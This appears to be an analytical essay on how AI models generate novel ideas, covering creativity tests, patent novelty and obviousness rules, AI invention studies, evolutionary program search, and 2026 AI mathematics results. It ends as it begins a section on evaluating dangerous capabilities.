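No test predicted how varied a model's answers would be. GPT-5.4 had the highest score on the Divergent Association Task, but 39 of its 40 answers included the word "quasar". Claude Sonnet 4.6 used "justice" in all 40 of its answers, even at a temperature of 2. Five base models had an average score of 77.4 and used 296 different words over 40 answers. After they were trained to follow instructions, their average score rose to 81.4, but the number of different words fell to 97.

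A model can therefore give semantically distant concepts as its standard answer, nearly the same ones every time, without relying on lucky sampling. The researchers ran this test at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2, and the models ranked in much the same order at each setting (correlations of 0.80 to 0.93). The scores could still have risen or fallen together with temperature, and no run used a temperature below 1.

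There is too little evidence to tell whether any of these tests is useful for research ideas. The adjusted figures come from only 18 models for Kombine and about 20 for LiveIdeaBench, where the comparison could reliably detect only correlations above roughly 0.56. LiveIdeaBench also uses language models to judge the ideas, so even a strong correlation would show only that a test predicts how those models rate ideas.

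## What do inventions and patents show?

An idea can score high for novelty with experts, the public or a semantic distance test even if someone has had it before. Patent examiners must check whether the invention in each application is new, and they follow written rules to do so. A patent's claims are sentences that define the invention as a list of elements. The examiner compares those elements with the prior art rather than rating how original the idea seems, which makes the test stricter than the lay ratings of product ideas.

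### One claim, two tests

*2131 Anticipation*, part of the US Patent and Trademark Office's manual for examiners, gives the rule for novelty. A claim lacks novelty if and only if a single earlier document contains every element of the claim, either stated outright or inherent in what the document describes.

A claim that passes can still fail as obvious. For this test the examiner may put several documents together, so that

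$$C \subseteq D_1 \cup D_2 \cup \dots \cup D_k$$

but also needs a reason why a person with ordinary skill in the field would have found the combination obvious.

A patent claim for the cactus backpack could describe a backpack with an outer panel of spines that condense moisture from the air, channels that carry the water away from the spines, and an internal reservoir that collects it. Suppose a search finds two earlier documents, both made up for this example.

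| Element | Hiking pack with a drinking bladder | Roof panel modeled on a cactus |
|---|---|---|
| Backpack | Yes | No |
| Spines that condense moisture | No | Yes |
| Channels that carry the water away | No | Yes |
| Internal reservoir | Yes | No, it drains to an outside tank |

The claim is novel because neither document has all four elements. The two documents together do, so the examiner next considers whether the claim is obvious. Under USPTO's *2141.01(a) Analogous and Nonanalogous Art*, the examiner can use a document to judge obviousness only if it comes from the same field as the invention or is reasonably pertinent to the inventor's problem. Roofing and luggage are different fields, but a device that takes water out of the air is clearly pertinent if the problem is how to get drinking water in a dry place.

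The examiner still needs a reason to combine the two. The USPTO accepts several, such as that the combination joins known elements by known methods with predictable results, or that design incentives or market forces may prompt someone to adapt work from one field for another. Hikers' need for water is a design incentive, so the claim will probably be rejected if engineers already knew that a small panel would collect enough to drink. It has a much better chance if they expected only a few drops and the claim specifies a new arrangement of channels that collects a liter a day.

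Describing an old thing in a new way doesn't make it novel. In a training example from USPTO's *Combined 102 and 103 Workshop* (2018), an earlier document described using the drug indomethacin to reduce inflammation. The new claim specified enough indomethacin to inhibit prostaglandin synthesis, which is how the drug reduces inflammation. The claim isn't novel, even though another document was needed to show that the drug works this way. If a model renames a known method, as in the "resonance graph" proposal, the result would lack novelty for much the same reason.

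In Gupta and Pruthi's plagiarism search, proposals that scored 5 would probably lack novelty, while those that scored 4 for mixing earlier methods could be novel but obvious.

Novelty alone is easy to achieve, because each added element makes it less likely that a single document contains them all. A backpack with water-collecting spines, a built-in chessboard and a pocket for three lemons is almost certainly novel. Random combinations would usually pass this test too, so patent law relies mostly on the obviousness test to separate inventions from arbitrary mixtures. *Patents after the Invention Machine* (de Rassenfosse, 2026) argues that AI's main effect on the patent system is to sharply reduce the cost of producing candidate inventions. Patents could then reward ideas that would have appeared anyway.

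Drawing on a source from a remote field can help a patent claim pass, because the examiner may be unable to cite that source against the claim or may find no reason to combine it with other prior art. Cross-domain analogies should therefore do well in patent examination if specialists wouldn't have made the connection.

### How much human invention is recombination?

Joining existing ideas is normal in human invention. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015) studied US patents from 1790 to 2010 using the technology codes the patent office assigns to each one. Most patents had more than one code. Roughly 60 percent introduced a combination of codes that no earlier patent had, and the rest reused an existing one. This split stayed steady for most of the period, although entirely new codes became much rarer. By this measure, recent inventors have mostly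 combined existing technologies in new ways.

The codes are a coarse measure because someone assigns them after the invention exists. Almost any research paper can also be described as a combination of concepts, as Zhao and colleagues found with their three disks. Still, the result weakens the objection that a model's output can't be inventive because it only recombines, since that objection would also apply to most human patents.

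Fleming (2001), in *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search*, measured a patent's usefulness by its later citations. Inventions that used unfamiliar components or combinations were less useful on average, but their usefulness varied more, so they included more failures and more breakthroughs.

Unfamiliar combinations can be less useful on average and still produce more breakthroughs. Suppose the usefulness of familiar combinations follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, while unfamiliar ones have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 5. If a breakthrough needs a score of 18, about 4 in 1,000 familiar combinations qualify, compared with about 23 in 1,000 unfamiliar ones. These numbers are invented, and real citation counts are much more skewed than a bell curve. But if language models follow the same pattern, experiments that compare only average ratings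 will undervalue unfamiliar combinations, which are worth generating when someone can produce many and reliably pick out the best.

Plain repeated sampling is therefore an important baseline for any system said to invent. If a method for building analogies does no better than sampling the same model many times and keeping the best answer, the analogies have added little.

### Reinventing the bladeless fan

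Dyson's bladeless fan, on sale since 2009, has blades hidden in its base. They push air through a narrow slit in a ring, and the fast stream drags the surrounding air along. Industrial ejectors work similarly, using a jet of fast fluid to lower the pressure and pull in slower fluid. In *Generative Agents for Innovation*, Sato (2024) tested whether GAI, a system made of copies of GPT-4o, could start from the ejector and arrive at the idea for the fan.

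Sato wrote fictional technical documents about household fans and ejectors and padded them with irrelevant details. The copies, or agents, then looked for functions the two devices share and mechanisms from one that could be used in the other. In some setups each agent also had an "internal state", in which it wrote several ideas, scored them for novelty, importance and agreement with the group, kept the best one and criticized it. Human assessment then scored each final proposal out of 8 by comparing it with the features of the real fan. The table shows four of the eight setups, each run ten times.

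| Setup | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no internal state | 2.4 | 1–5 |
| One agent with an internal state | 5.1 | 4–7 |
| Five agents, no internal states | 3.7 | 1–6 |
| Five agents with internal states and different priorities | 5.3 | 3–7 |

The internal state clearly helped. The other four agents may have added nothing, since the difference between 5.1 and 5.3 has a standard error of about 0.5.

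Sato didn't include a best-of-many baseline, but the ten plain runs allow a crude one. The best of them scored 5, about the same as an average run with an internal state, so a perfect judge picking the best of ten plain runs would have roughly matched one run with an internal state. A real inventor has no such judge, because nobody can score a proposal against a product that doesn't exist yet. But a run with an internal state also calls the model many more times than a plain one, and uses many of those calls to generate ideas and select among them.

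A bigger problem is that GPT-4o had almost certainly read about the Dyson fan in training, and a prompt that forbids the model to use this knowledge can't remove it. One agent proposed using the ejector's flow "to create a bladeless fan", which is the product's common name. Sato also chose ejectors as the source because they lead to the known answer, so the agents never had to find the source themselves. The experiment is decent evidence that a model can work out an analogy when someone supplies both the source and the target, but it isn't evidence of invention.

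In a second experiment, Sato replaced the ejector with ten other sources, such as airbags, cooling mats and small hydropower plants, but didn't score the results. Four of the ten led to almost the same proposal, smart sensors that adjust the fan automatically. This is a stock idea for any household appliance and owes little to a hydropower plant. The single plain agent took a more specific idea from the airbag, blades that retract into a housing when the fan is off. Sato counts this among the plain agent's less coherent proposals, but it's closer to a real analogy than the sensors are.

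### Frogs, snails and bike racks

*BIOSPARK* (Kang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for people who look to nature for design ideas. The tool starts with known examples from AskNature, a website about biological mechanisms, and places their species on the tree of life. GPT-4 then suggests mechanisms from branches with few examples. When a user saves one, the tool adds two "sparks", short proposals for applying the mechanism to the user's problem. For example, one spark proposes a low-friction coating for a bike mount, based on snail mucus.

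Twelve people, half of them with experience in user-interface design, spent 20 minutes with BioSpark and 20 minutes with AskNature and ChatGPT. They used one set of tools to design a stair-climbing wheelchair and the other to design a bike rack for a sedan. The paper's first author and a doctoral student who builds wheelchair technology then rated the ideas without knowing which tools had produced them.

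| | AskNature and ChatGPT | BioSpark |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| Value | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Feasibility | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| Ideas per person | 5.5 | 10.3 |

The gain in novelty is large, and the two judges agreed closely on it. The control group also had a language model, which makes this a better comparison than one with no model in the control group. However, BioSpark searched more widely, wrote out the transfer for the user and kept everything on one screen, and Kang and colleagues didn't test these features separately. They also didn't ask GPT-4 for a few hundred bike racks with no biology in the prompt, so the effect of the analogies is unknown. The judges rated an idea as novel if it seemed unusual in the world, and the rating didn't include a patent search.

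BioSpark also showed the same repetition that other researchers found with repeated sampling. When Kang and colleagues generated several sparks from one mechanism, they were very similar, even though the prompt asked for variety. Including the 20 most recent sparks in the prompt raised their average semantic distance from 0.17 to 0.24.

### TRIZ, and three methods that agree

The Soviet engineer Genrich Altshuller developed the TRIZ method by studying patents. The user describes a problem as a contradiction, in which improving one property makes another worse, and looks up which of 40 inventive principles might resolve it. For example, a stronger bike rack is usually heavier, and a principle such as segmentation (dividing an object into parts) may help. Because the same principles apply in every industry, TRIZ is partly a tool for carrying solutions between fields.

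*IdeaForge* (Bose, 2026) combines TRIZ with Design Thinking, which starts from users' needs, and SCAMPER, a checklist of changes such as "substitute" and "combine". An agent for each method turns a user's idea into one candidate patent claim. Software then links claims with similar embeddings, ranks them and drafts a patent. Bose ran the system on five ideas, including a Hindi voice assistant for legal questions in rural India.

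No person judged the claims. A formula ranked them, giving the most weight to agreement between methods. Bose treats such agreement as a sign that a claim is not obvious, but I think it suggests the opposite, because if three textbook methods all produce the same claim, an ordinary practitioner would probably reach it too.

The agreement also means little in itself. All three claims described the voice assistant that the user had entered, so similarity scores between 0.82 and 0.84 are unsurprising. The model, TinyLlama, has only 1.1 billion parameters and often returned malformed text. When it did, the software filled in default wording. Bose did not compare the system with repeated sampling, and compared it with single methods only through short descriptions, without measurements.

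Unlike GAI and BioSpark, IdeaForge checks for prior art. It searches the research-paper site arXiv by keyword and lowers a claim's score for each related paper. Bose acknowledges that this misses commercial patents, the main concern in a real application. So none of the three projects compared its inventions with the patent record, and we can't tell from their results how many would pass even the novelty test. A proper study would run the same professional search on model inventions, plain samples from the same model and human inventions.

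### Do formal methods beat a simple request?

*IDEAFix* tested TRIZ and other methods on a much larger scale. The researchers wrote 81 design tasks, such as designing an irrigation system or a way to buy train tickets online, and varied them by adding adjectives. Five models, including GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast, answered each version under 25 prompts. Some prompts explained a formal method step by step, while others just asked for ideas outside the usual categories. The researchers kept each model's temperature fixed.

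An idea's novelty score was its embedding distance from the nearest idea that two ordinary prompts had produced. A high score therefore means that the idea is unlike what models write by default, though it may already exist in the prior art. No people rated the ideas. The table shows one ordinary prompt and, for each other approach, the version with the highest average novelty.

| Prompt | Ideas per list | Average novelty | Novelty of the top five ideas |
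|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 24.2 | 0.468 | 0.586 |
| Simple request to think differently | 23.6 | 0.525 | 0.633 |
| Brainstorming | 30.3 | 0.498 | 0.616 |
| TRIZ | 9.3 | 0.542 | 0.597 |
| SCAMPER | 11.7 | 0.494 | 0.554 |
| Design Thinking | 14.1 | 0.477 | 0.557 |

In *IDEAFix*, one of the four TRIZ prompts had the highest average novelty of all 25 prompts. The simple prompt beat it only on the top five ideas, and the simple prompt's lists were more than twice as long. According to a workshop slide for the paper, simple prompts boost novelty more than complex methods, including TRIZ. That is true of SCAMPER, Design Thinking and the other three TRIZ prompts.

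Longer lists tend to have better top ideas because they contain more attempts. If the scores within a list follow a bell curve, the best five of 24 ideas average about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, while the best five of nine average about 0.65. Both the ordinary prompt and the TRIZ prompt fit this pattern with a standard deviation of roughly 0.085. With 24 ideas of the same average quality, the TRIZ prompt's top five would have an average score of about 0.65, slightly ahead of the ordinary prompt's. That assumes the extra ideas would be as novel as the first nine, and they may well not be.

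This is close to a direct comparison of structure and repeated attempts. The TRIZ prompt moved the whole list further from the default, but the ordinary prompt almost matched it in the top five by producing more ideas. The simple prompt did some of both and took far less effort than a formal method.

The wording of the task also affected novelty. Surprising adjectives, especially negative ones, raised it. All five models produced less novel ideas on classic creativity tasks from the research literature, which the models may have seen in training. Across all these conditions, the models' ideas still resembled each other and leaned heavily toward digital technology.

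### Can a model do the examiner's job?

Automated novelty checks would make model inventions much easier to test, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In *Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?*, Ikoma and Mitamura (2025) tested models on real US patent applications in computing. For each test case, they gave a model a claim and the passages an examiner had cited against the application, and asked whether the claim was novel. Half the claims were original versions that the examiner had rejected, and half were amended versions that the patent office had approved.

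When the models could see the prior art, the best of them, Llama 3 70B, scored 62 percent, where guessing would score 50. The models did better without the prior art. GPT-4o scored 73 percent from the claim alone, but no more than 58 percent when it also had the cited passages. It can't have been judging novelty from the claim alone, since it had nothing to compare the claim with. It was probably responding to style, because applicants add detail to get past a rejection. Before the researchers balanced their training data for length, the novel claims averaged 216 words and the others 112.

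One of the two researchers tried 20 cases and got 12 right with the prior art and 13 without it. The task is hard for people too, at least when they have only excerpts and no drawings.

*Is It Novel and Why?* (Knappich, Hätty and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that is harder to pass by guessing. It uses 3,658 claims from European patent records in which the examiner had matched individual features of a claim to passages in an earlier document. A model has to find those passages and identify which features are new before judging the whole claim. Language models did better at the first two steps than methods based on embedding similarity. Unlike classifiers trained for the task, language models also did about as well on cases chosen to defeat stylistic shortcuts as on ordinary ones.

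Checking feature by feature gives a person something to verify, but small errors add up. The claims have about six features on average. If a model judges each one correctly 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all six right only

$$0.95^6 \approx 74\%$$

of the time. Recognizing that a claim is old requires a match for every feature, so a single missed passage can make an old invention look new.

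Both tests also supply the model with the relevant document. For a new invention, someone must first find that document among millions, and automated plagiarism checks failed at this step on research ideas. Neither test covers obviousness, the harder question for anything that recombines known parts. Models newer than GPT-4o should be better at comparing a claim with a document, but that doesn't help if the search misses the right document.

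### Who had the idea?

The patent office also has to decide who counts as the inventor when a model was involved. USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025) replaced guidance from February 2024. Under the new guidance, only a human can be an inventor. The office classes AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment and research databases, but accepts that they may "provide services and generate ideas".

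The test is conception, meaning that a person formed a definite idea of the complete, working invention. A general goal or research plan isn't enough. The 2024 guidance applied the rules for joint inventors to people working with AI, and the new version drops this because a model can't be a joint inventor. According to the patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025), the underlying law hasn't changed, and a new administration that favors granting patents has only shifted the emphasis.

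A person might ask a model to improve a backpack using a cactus and receive the complete design. The person gave only a general goal, and the model produced the specific solution. The person now understands the design well enough to describe every part of it, but it's unclear whether understanding a model's idea amounts to conceiving it. The guidance has no worked example of such a case and no rule for an invention that no human conceived. It is stricter for new plant varieties, since the inventor must have contributed to creating the plant as well as recognizing that it was unique.

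Conception depends on what was in a person's mind, not on whether the model found the design through random sampling, an analogy or a passage in its training data. A design copied from an old patent would fail the novelty requirement no matter who conceived it. The office also presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors, and the guidance doesn't require them to disclose what a model contributed, so researchers can't use patent records to count how many granted inventions began as a model's output.

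## Where do new results come from when each answer can be checked?

A computer can check some kinds of answers quickly and with little effort. It can run a program and time it, count the points in a set, or go through a formal proof line by line. When checking is this easy, a model can be wrong nearly every time and still be useful, so chance could matter much more here than in experiments where people read every idea.

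### Variation and selection

In *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes*, the psychologist Donald Campbell (1960) argued that every real gain in knowledge requires a way to produce variations, a way to select among them by a consistent standard, and a way to preserve the ones selected. By "blind" he meant that a correct variation is no more likely to turn up when it is needed than at any other time, though some variations can be more likely than others.

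Suppose a better algorithm needs five changes, made in order, and each random edit has a 1 in 100 chance of being the right next one. With variation alone, the system has to get all five right in a row, which happens about once in $100^5$, or ten billion, attempts. If it also tests every edit and keeps the ones that help, each change takes 100 tries on average, and the whole algorithm takes about 500. A system with only selection cannot find the algorithm, because it can only return the best program it started with.

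This saves work only if partial progress improves the score. If the first four changes made no measurable difference, the system would have no basis for keeping them. Proofs have this problem because a checker rejects a proof with even one missing step. A mathematician or a model can get around it by proving smaller statements separately.

### How many tries does a rare idea need?

If each try succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. When the tries are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

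$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 0.1 percent chance of success per try, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 1 percent in ten tries, 63 percent in 1,000, and 95 percent in 3,000. Someone who sees only the successful try could easily overestimate the model's chance of success on a single try.

The formula fails when the tries are correlated. Suppose that on one problem in ten the model knows a workable approach and succeeds in 1 percent of its tries, and that it has no chance on the other nine. The average chance per try is still 0.1 percent, but 1,000 tries now solve only about 10 percent of the problems, and further tries add almost nothing. Samples from one model tend to repeat the same few ideas, so real searches probably fall between these two cases. When tries are correlated, varying the approach helps more than repeating the same one.

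The checker's accuracy matters as much as the number of tries. If one answer in 1,000 is right and the checker accepts 1 percent of the wrong ones, about ten wrong answers pass for every right one. Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof, removes this problem. This is one reason mathematics suits this kind of search well.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, applied this to open problems in 2023 (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models*). One problem was to find large cap sets, which are collections of points with no three on a line. In eight dimensions, each point is a list of eight numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. That gives $3^8 = 6{,}561$ points, and far too many possible collections to try them all.

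The model doesn't write down the points. It writes a short function that gives each point a priority, and the system repeats a loop:

1. It takes two earlier versions of the function from a database, favoring those with high scores.
2. It shows them to the language model in order of score and asks for the next version.
3. It runs the new function, adds points to the set in order of priority, and skips any point that would complete a line.
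4. It discards programs that crash or run too long, and stores the rest with their scores.

FunSearch divides the database into separate groups called islands to keep the search from settling on one approach. Every few hours, it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each of them with a good program from a surviving island.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest previously known had 496. Only four of 140 runs reached 512, and a run could use around a million samples from the model. Each run starts from scratch, so it is fairly reasonable to treat the runs as independent. At a rate of four in 140, ten runs would have about a 25 percent chance of finding a set that large, and 140 runs would have a 98 percent chance.

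*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to FunSearch, which edits whole programs instead of one function, uses stronger models, and puts more information about earlier attempts in the prompt. It needs thousands of samples rather than millions. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49.

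Novikov and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time and compared how well each version scored on matrix multiplication and on packing spheres around a central sphere.

- **Without evolution,** the model received the same starting program every time, so good attempts were not built on. Scores were clearly lower.
- **With only a small model,** scores were also lower, even though the loop stayed the same.
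- **Without the extra context in the prompt,** the model knew less about the problem, and it did worse again.

The first comparison includes the repeated-sampling baseline that the invention studies lacked, and its result favors building on selected attempts over drawing many independent ones. The other two comparisons show that the quality of the variations matters too. These variations aren't blind in Campbell's sense, because the prompt contains earlier programs and indicates which did better.

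None of these tests isolates the diversity mechanism. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), which describes a similar system, comes closer. When the task was to pack circles into a square, always building on the best program so far did worse than choosing among good programs with some randomness. Rejecting near-copies of existing programs also helped. So randomness helped here, mainly in the choice of which programs to build on.

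### The mathematics of 2026

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted how many of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The answer was 32, when the earlier record for a full year was four. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best known of them all, with internal Claude models.

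djbinder found no support for the idea that models mostly find counterexamples, which seems plausible because a fast search can test many candidates and needs only one success. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

The largest group of results came on October 6, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures. The model fully solved 63 percent of the problems and settled special cases of another 27 percent. Counterexamples made up 21 percent, close to the share in djbinder's count. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 percent. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

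### How many attempts did it take?

OpenAI attributed almost all of these results to a single agent working from a single prompt, according to a *Scientific American* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The company's earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars in computing. This suggests that the October results needed little search, although an agent could still have drawn many samples from one prompt.

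TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Of these, 372, or about 9 percent, led to a published result. If the chance of success had been 0.1 percent per problem, only about four would have. The model succeeded far too often for luck to explain the results, whatever it did with each prompt.

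It is harder to tell what happened within a single problem. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. That many tokens would allow 10 to 200 separate attempts of 100,000 tokens each. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 10 percent with 10 attempts and about 87 percent with 200.

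The model may have carried out variation and selection without showing it. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes the Pro setting as using parallel computation when it answers, and the unreleased model could work similarly. The tokens could also belong to one long chain of thought, in which the model tries an approach, finds a gap and goes back. This is also variation and selection, but the model can use earlier attempts to improve later ones.

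OpenAI published prompts, and condensed summaries of the model's attempts, for only ten of the proofs. Henry Wilton, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), objected that the company hadn't shared how it chose problems or how often the model failed. The figure of 4,000 partly answers the second complaint, but it doesn't show how many problems OpenAI tried more than once or how many samples a prompt produced.

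The cost figures have the same gap. If failures cost as much as successes, the October project cost between $400,000 and $4 million. For ten earlier results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. That wording may exclude failed attempts on other problems, so the figure may not cover the whole search.

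A model is more likely to solve a problem if it gets more tries, so a benchmark can make results easier to interpret by fixing the number in advance. According to *About FrontierMath* (2026), Epoch AI runs each model four times on each open problem, with up to a million tokens of output per run. A model with a 1 percent chance per run would solve such a problem about 4 percent of the time. The same model would look much stronger if its results were announced after 200 runs.

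### What was the decisive step?

Mathematicians have described the central ideas of a few of these proofs well enough to ask where they came from.

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is about functions that take a string of bits and give a number between 0 and 1. Each can be written as a polynomial, whose degree $d$ is the largest number of bits multiplied together in any term. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in the output when that bit flips. The conjecture is that if the output varies noticeably and the degree is low, at least one bit has a sizable influence. If it is true, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs to answer them on most inputs.

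Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, gives a bound of

$$\max_i \mathrm{Inf}_i(f) \geq c\, \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)^{5/2}}{d^6}$$

for a constant $c$ and functions with values between −1 and 1. For bounded polynomials in general, all earlier bounds had shrunk exponentially as the degree grew.

The proof uses fractional certificates. A certificate at an input $x$ gives each bit a weight, chosen so that flipping any group of bits changes the output by no more than the group's total weight. Other researchers had already shown that every bounded function of degree $d$ has certificates whose weights sum to at most a constant times $d^2$. The remaining step was to show that a function whose certificates have small total weight must have an influential bit.

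For a function $f$ that outputs only 0 or 1, with certificates $\lambda_x$, the new inequality is

$$\max_i \mathrm{Inf}_i(f) \geq 4\; \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[f(x)=1]}{\lVert \lambda_x \rVert_1}\right] \mathbb{E}_y\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[f(y)=0]}{\lVert \lambda_y \rVert_1}\right]$$

where $\lVert \lambda_x \rVert_1$ is the cost. To apply it to a polynomial $p$, the proof asks only whether $p(x)$ is above some threshold $t$. The weights then have to be divided by $|p(x) - t|$, so certificates become very expensive for inputs close to the threshold. An inequality based on the highest cost would be useless at this point. This one averages one over the cost, so the expensive inputs contribute almost nothing.

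In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) explain that a worst-case version already followed from earlier work, up to polynomial factors. As far as they know, the averaged version was new even for ordinary certificates. They also connect each main step to earlier ideas about functions of bits and about probability in combinatorics. In 2023, Lovett and Zhang had linked the problem to fractional certificates and suggested a different inequality to finish the argument, but Blanc and colleagues describe a counterexample to that inequality.

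This proof therefore extended known methods, most of them from the same or neighboring fields, and added a new inequality where the earlier plan had failed. It also came from an organized search, in which Turturean's company, Physical Superintelligence, ran many instances of a non-public Anthropic model that looked for existing ideas, proposed new ones, combined and tested them, and supervised each other. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) reports that the system had a proof on the third day and then improved it twice. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), even Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, is unsure how much of the credit belongs to this setup and how much to the model.

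Two of OpenAI's October solutions are better examples of using a tool from one field in another. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favorite trick from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over a long time. It replaces a manifold, a kind of curved space, with a measurable foliated object, which is made of layers and described using measure theory, the mathematics of size and volume. Proofs and Prompts reports that Sauer was surprised to find this trick in the solutions to problems 207 and 335, which he considered about as far apart as two problems could be.

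However, people had already taken the trick the furthest, from ergodic theory to geometry. Sauer had used it there with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work. Both papers appear in the solutions. The model found two more problems where the trick worked, which still takes a good sense of what kind of problem it suits. A randomly chosen paper would rarely have fitted both problems.

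In number theory, the October release included a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says that all the important zeros of a function that governs the spacing of the prime numbers have a real part of 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Its paper contains a new sieve, a method for filtering whole numbers, but describes its main contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. This combines closely related methods, but OpenAI also said that the result did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it required far more than three hours of computing.

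The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is harder to describe as a combination. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is extremely hard to find an approximate answer even slightly better than current methods give. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written by her husband, quotes messages in which she described a completely new code (a way of spreading information over a longer string) built by a strange recursive construction. She would have expected one of two other codes. This was her reaction on the first night to a paper she found nearly unreadable, and a closer reading may turn up related codes.

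These accounts are biased toward borrowed ideas, which are easier to spot than new ones, especially since a proof has to cite what it builds on. Sauer, for example, recognized the trick because it was his own. The accounts are good evidence of what the proofs contain but weaker evidence of how the models found them.

We also can't tell from these cases how much the random draws mattered, because nobody has published a comparison of the same problems run with and without random sampling. The high success rate per prompt and the close fit between tool and problem make pure chance implausible, but they are compatible with a search in which sampling supplies many reasonable attempts and checking rejects most of them.

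Some of the new techniques were useful beyond the first problem they solved. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a 1946 claim about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the company was testing the general-purpose model on a collection of problems posed by Paul Erdős. A week later, human researchers adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

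### Correct but not necessarily new

Lean checks whether a proof is correct, not whether someone has already published it. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to Erdős problems, but the model had found them in the existing literature. The executive later deleted the post. The risk of mistaking a published result for a new one is small for a famous conjecture, because specialists would know about a proof, but it is greater for obscure problems and outside mathematics.

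A dispute in biology shows how hard this question can be. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists use to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN reported his account in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026). He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told *The New York Times* that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its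 biology team can't read them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026).

Several explanations fit these facts. Two groups searching the same kinds of databases for systems like CRISPR could find the same one independently, because the enzymes exist in nature. In that case the finding would be new to the agents, but the Copenhagen team would have had it first. A person at Anthropic could also have steered the agents toward a promising family of enzymes without knowing about the Copenhagen work. If the team's conversations had somehow reached the model, the agents would have been repeating a known result, but Anthropic's statement contradicts this.

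A prior-art search can't show which of these histories is correct, because the Copenhagen work was unpublished. The agents' full logs would help, because they would record what instructions people gave, when the enzymes first appeared, and how many other candidates the agents rejected. Someone could also repeat the enzyme search with a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team shared anything. If that model found the same enzymes from the same instructions, we could explain the discovery without a leak, though the instructions might still contain the decisive hint.

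## How should evaluators test for dangerous new capabilities?

Before AI companies release a powerful model, they test whether it could help someone cause severe harm. Tests are easiest to write for harms that people already understand, because evaluators know what a correct answer looks like. A test for something both new and dangerous has no answer key, and trying out the model's ideas could be dangerous. Evaluators have to rely on failures, small samples and harmless substitutes, and what they can conclude from these depends on where a model's new ideas come from.

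### Known harms and new ones

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that sets thresholds, the levels of capability that call for stronger protections. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training enough extra help to "create known biological or chemical threats". It reaches the Critical level if it can help an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector". It can also reach Critical if, when connected to the right equipment, it could complete the whole process of creating a known biological threat without human involvement.

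In June 2025, OpenAI expected its next models to reach the High level soon. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said models were not yet creating completely unknown biological threats (Fortune, 2025).

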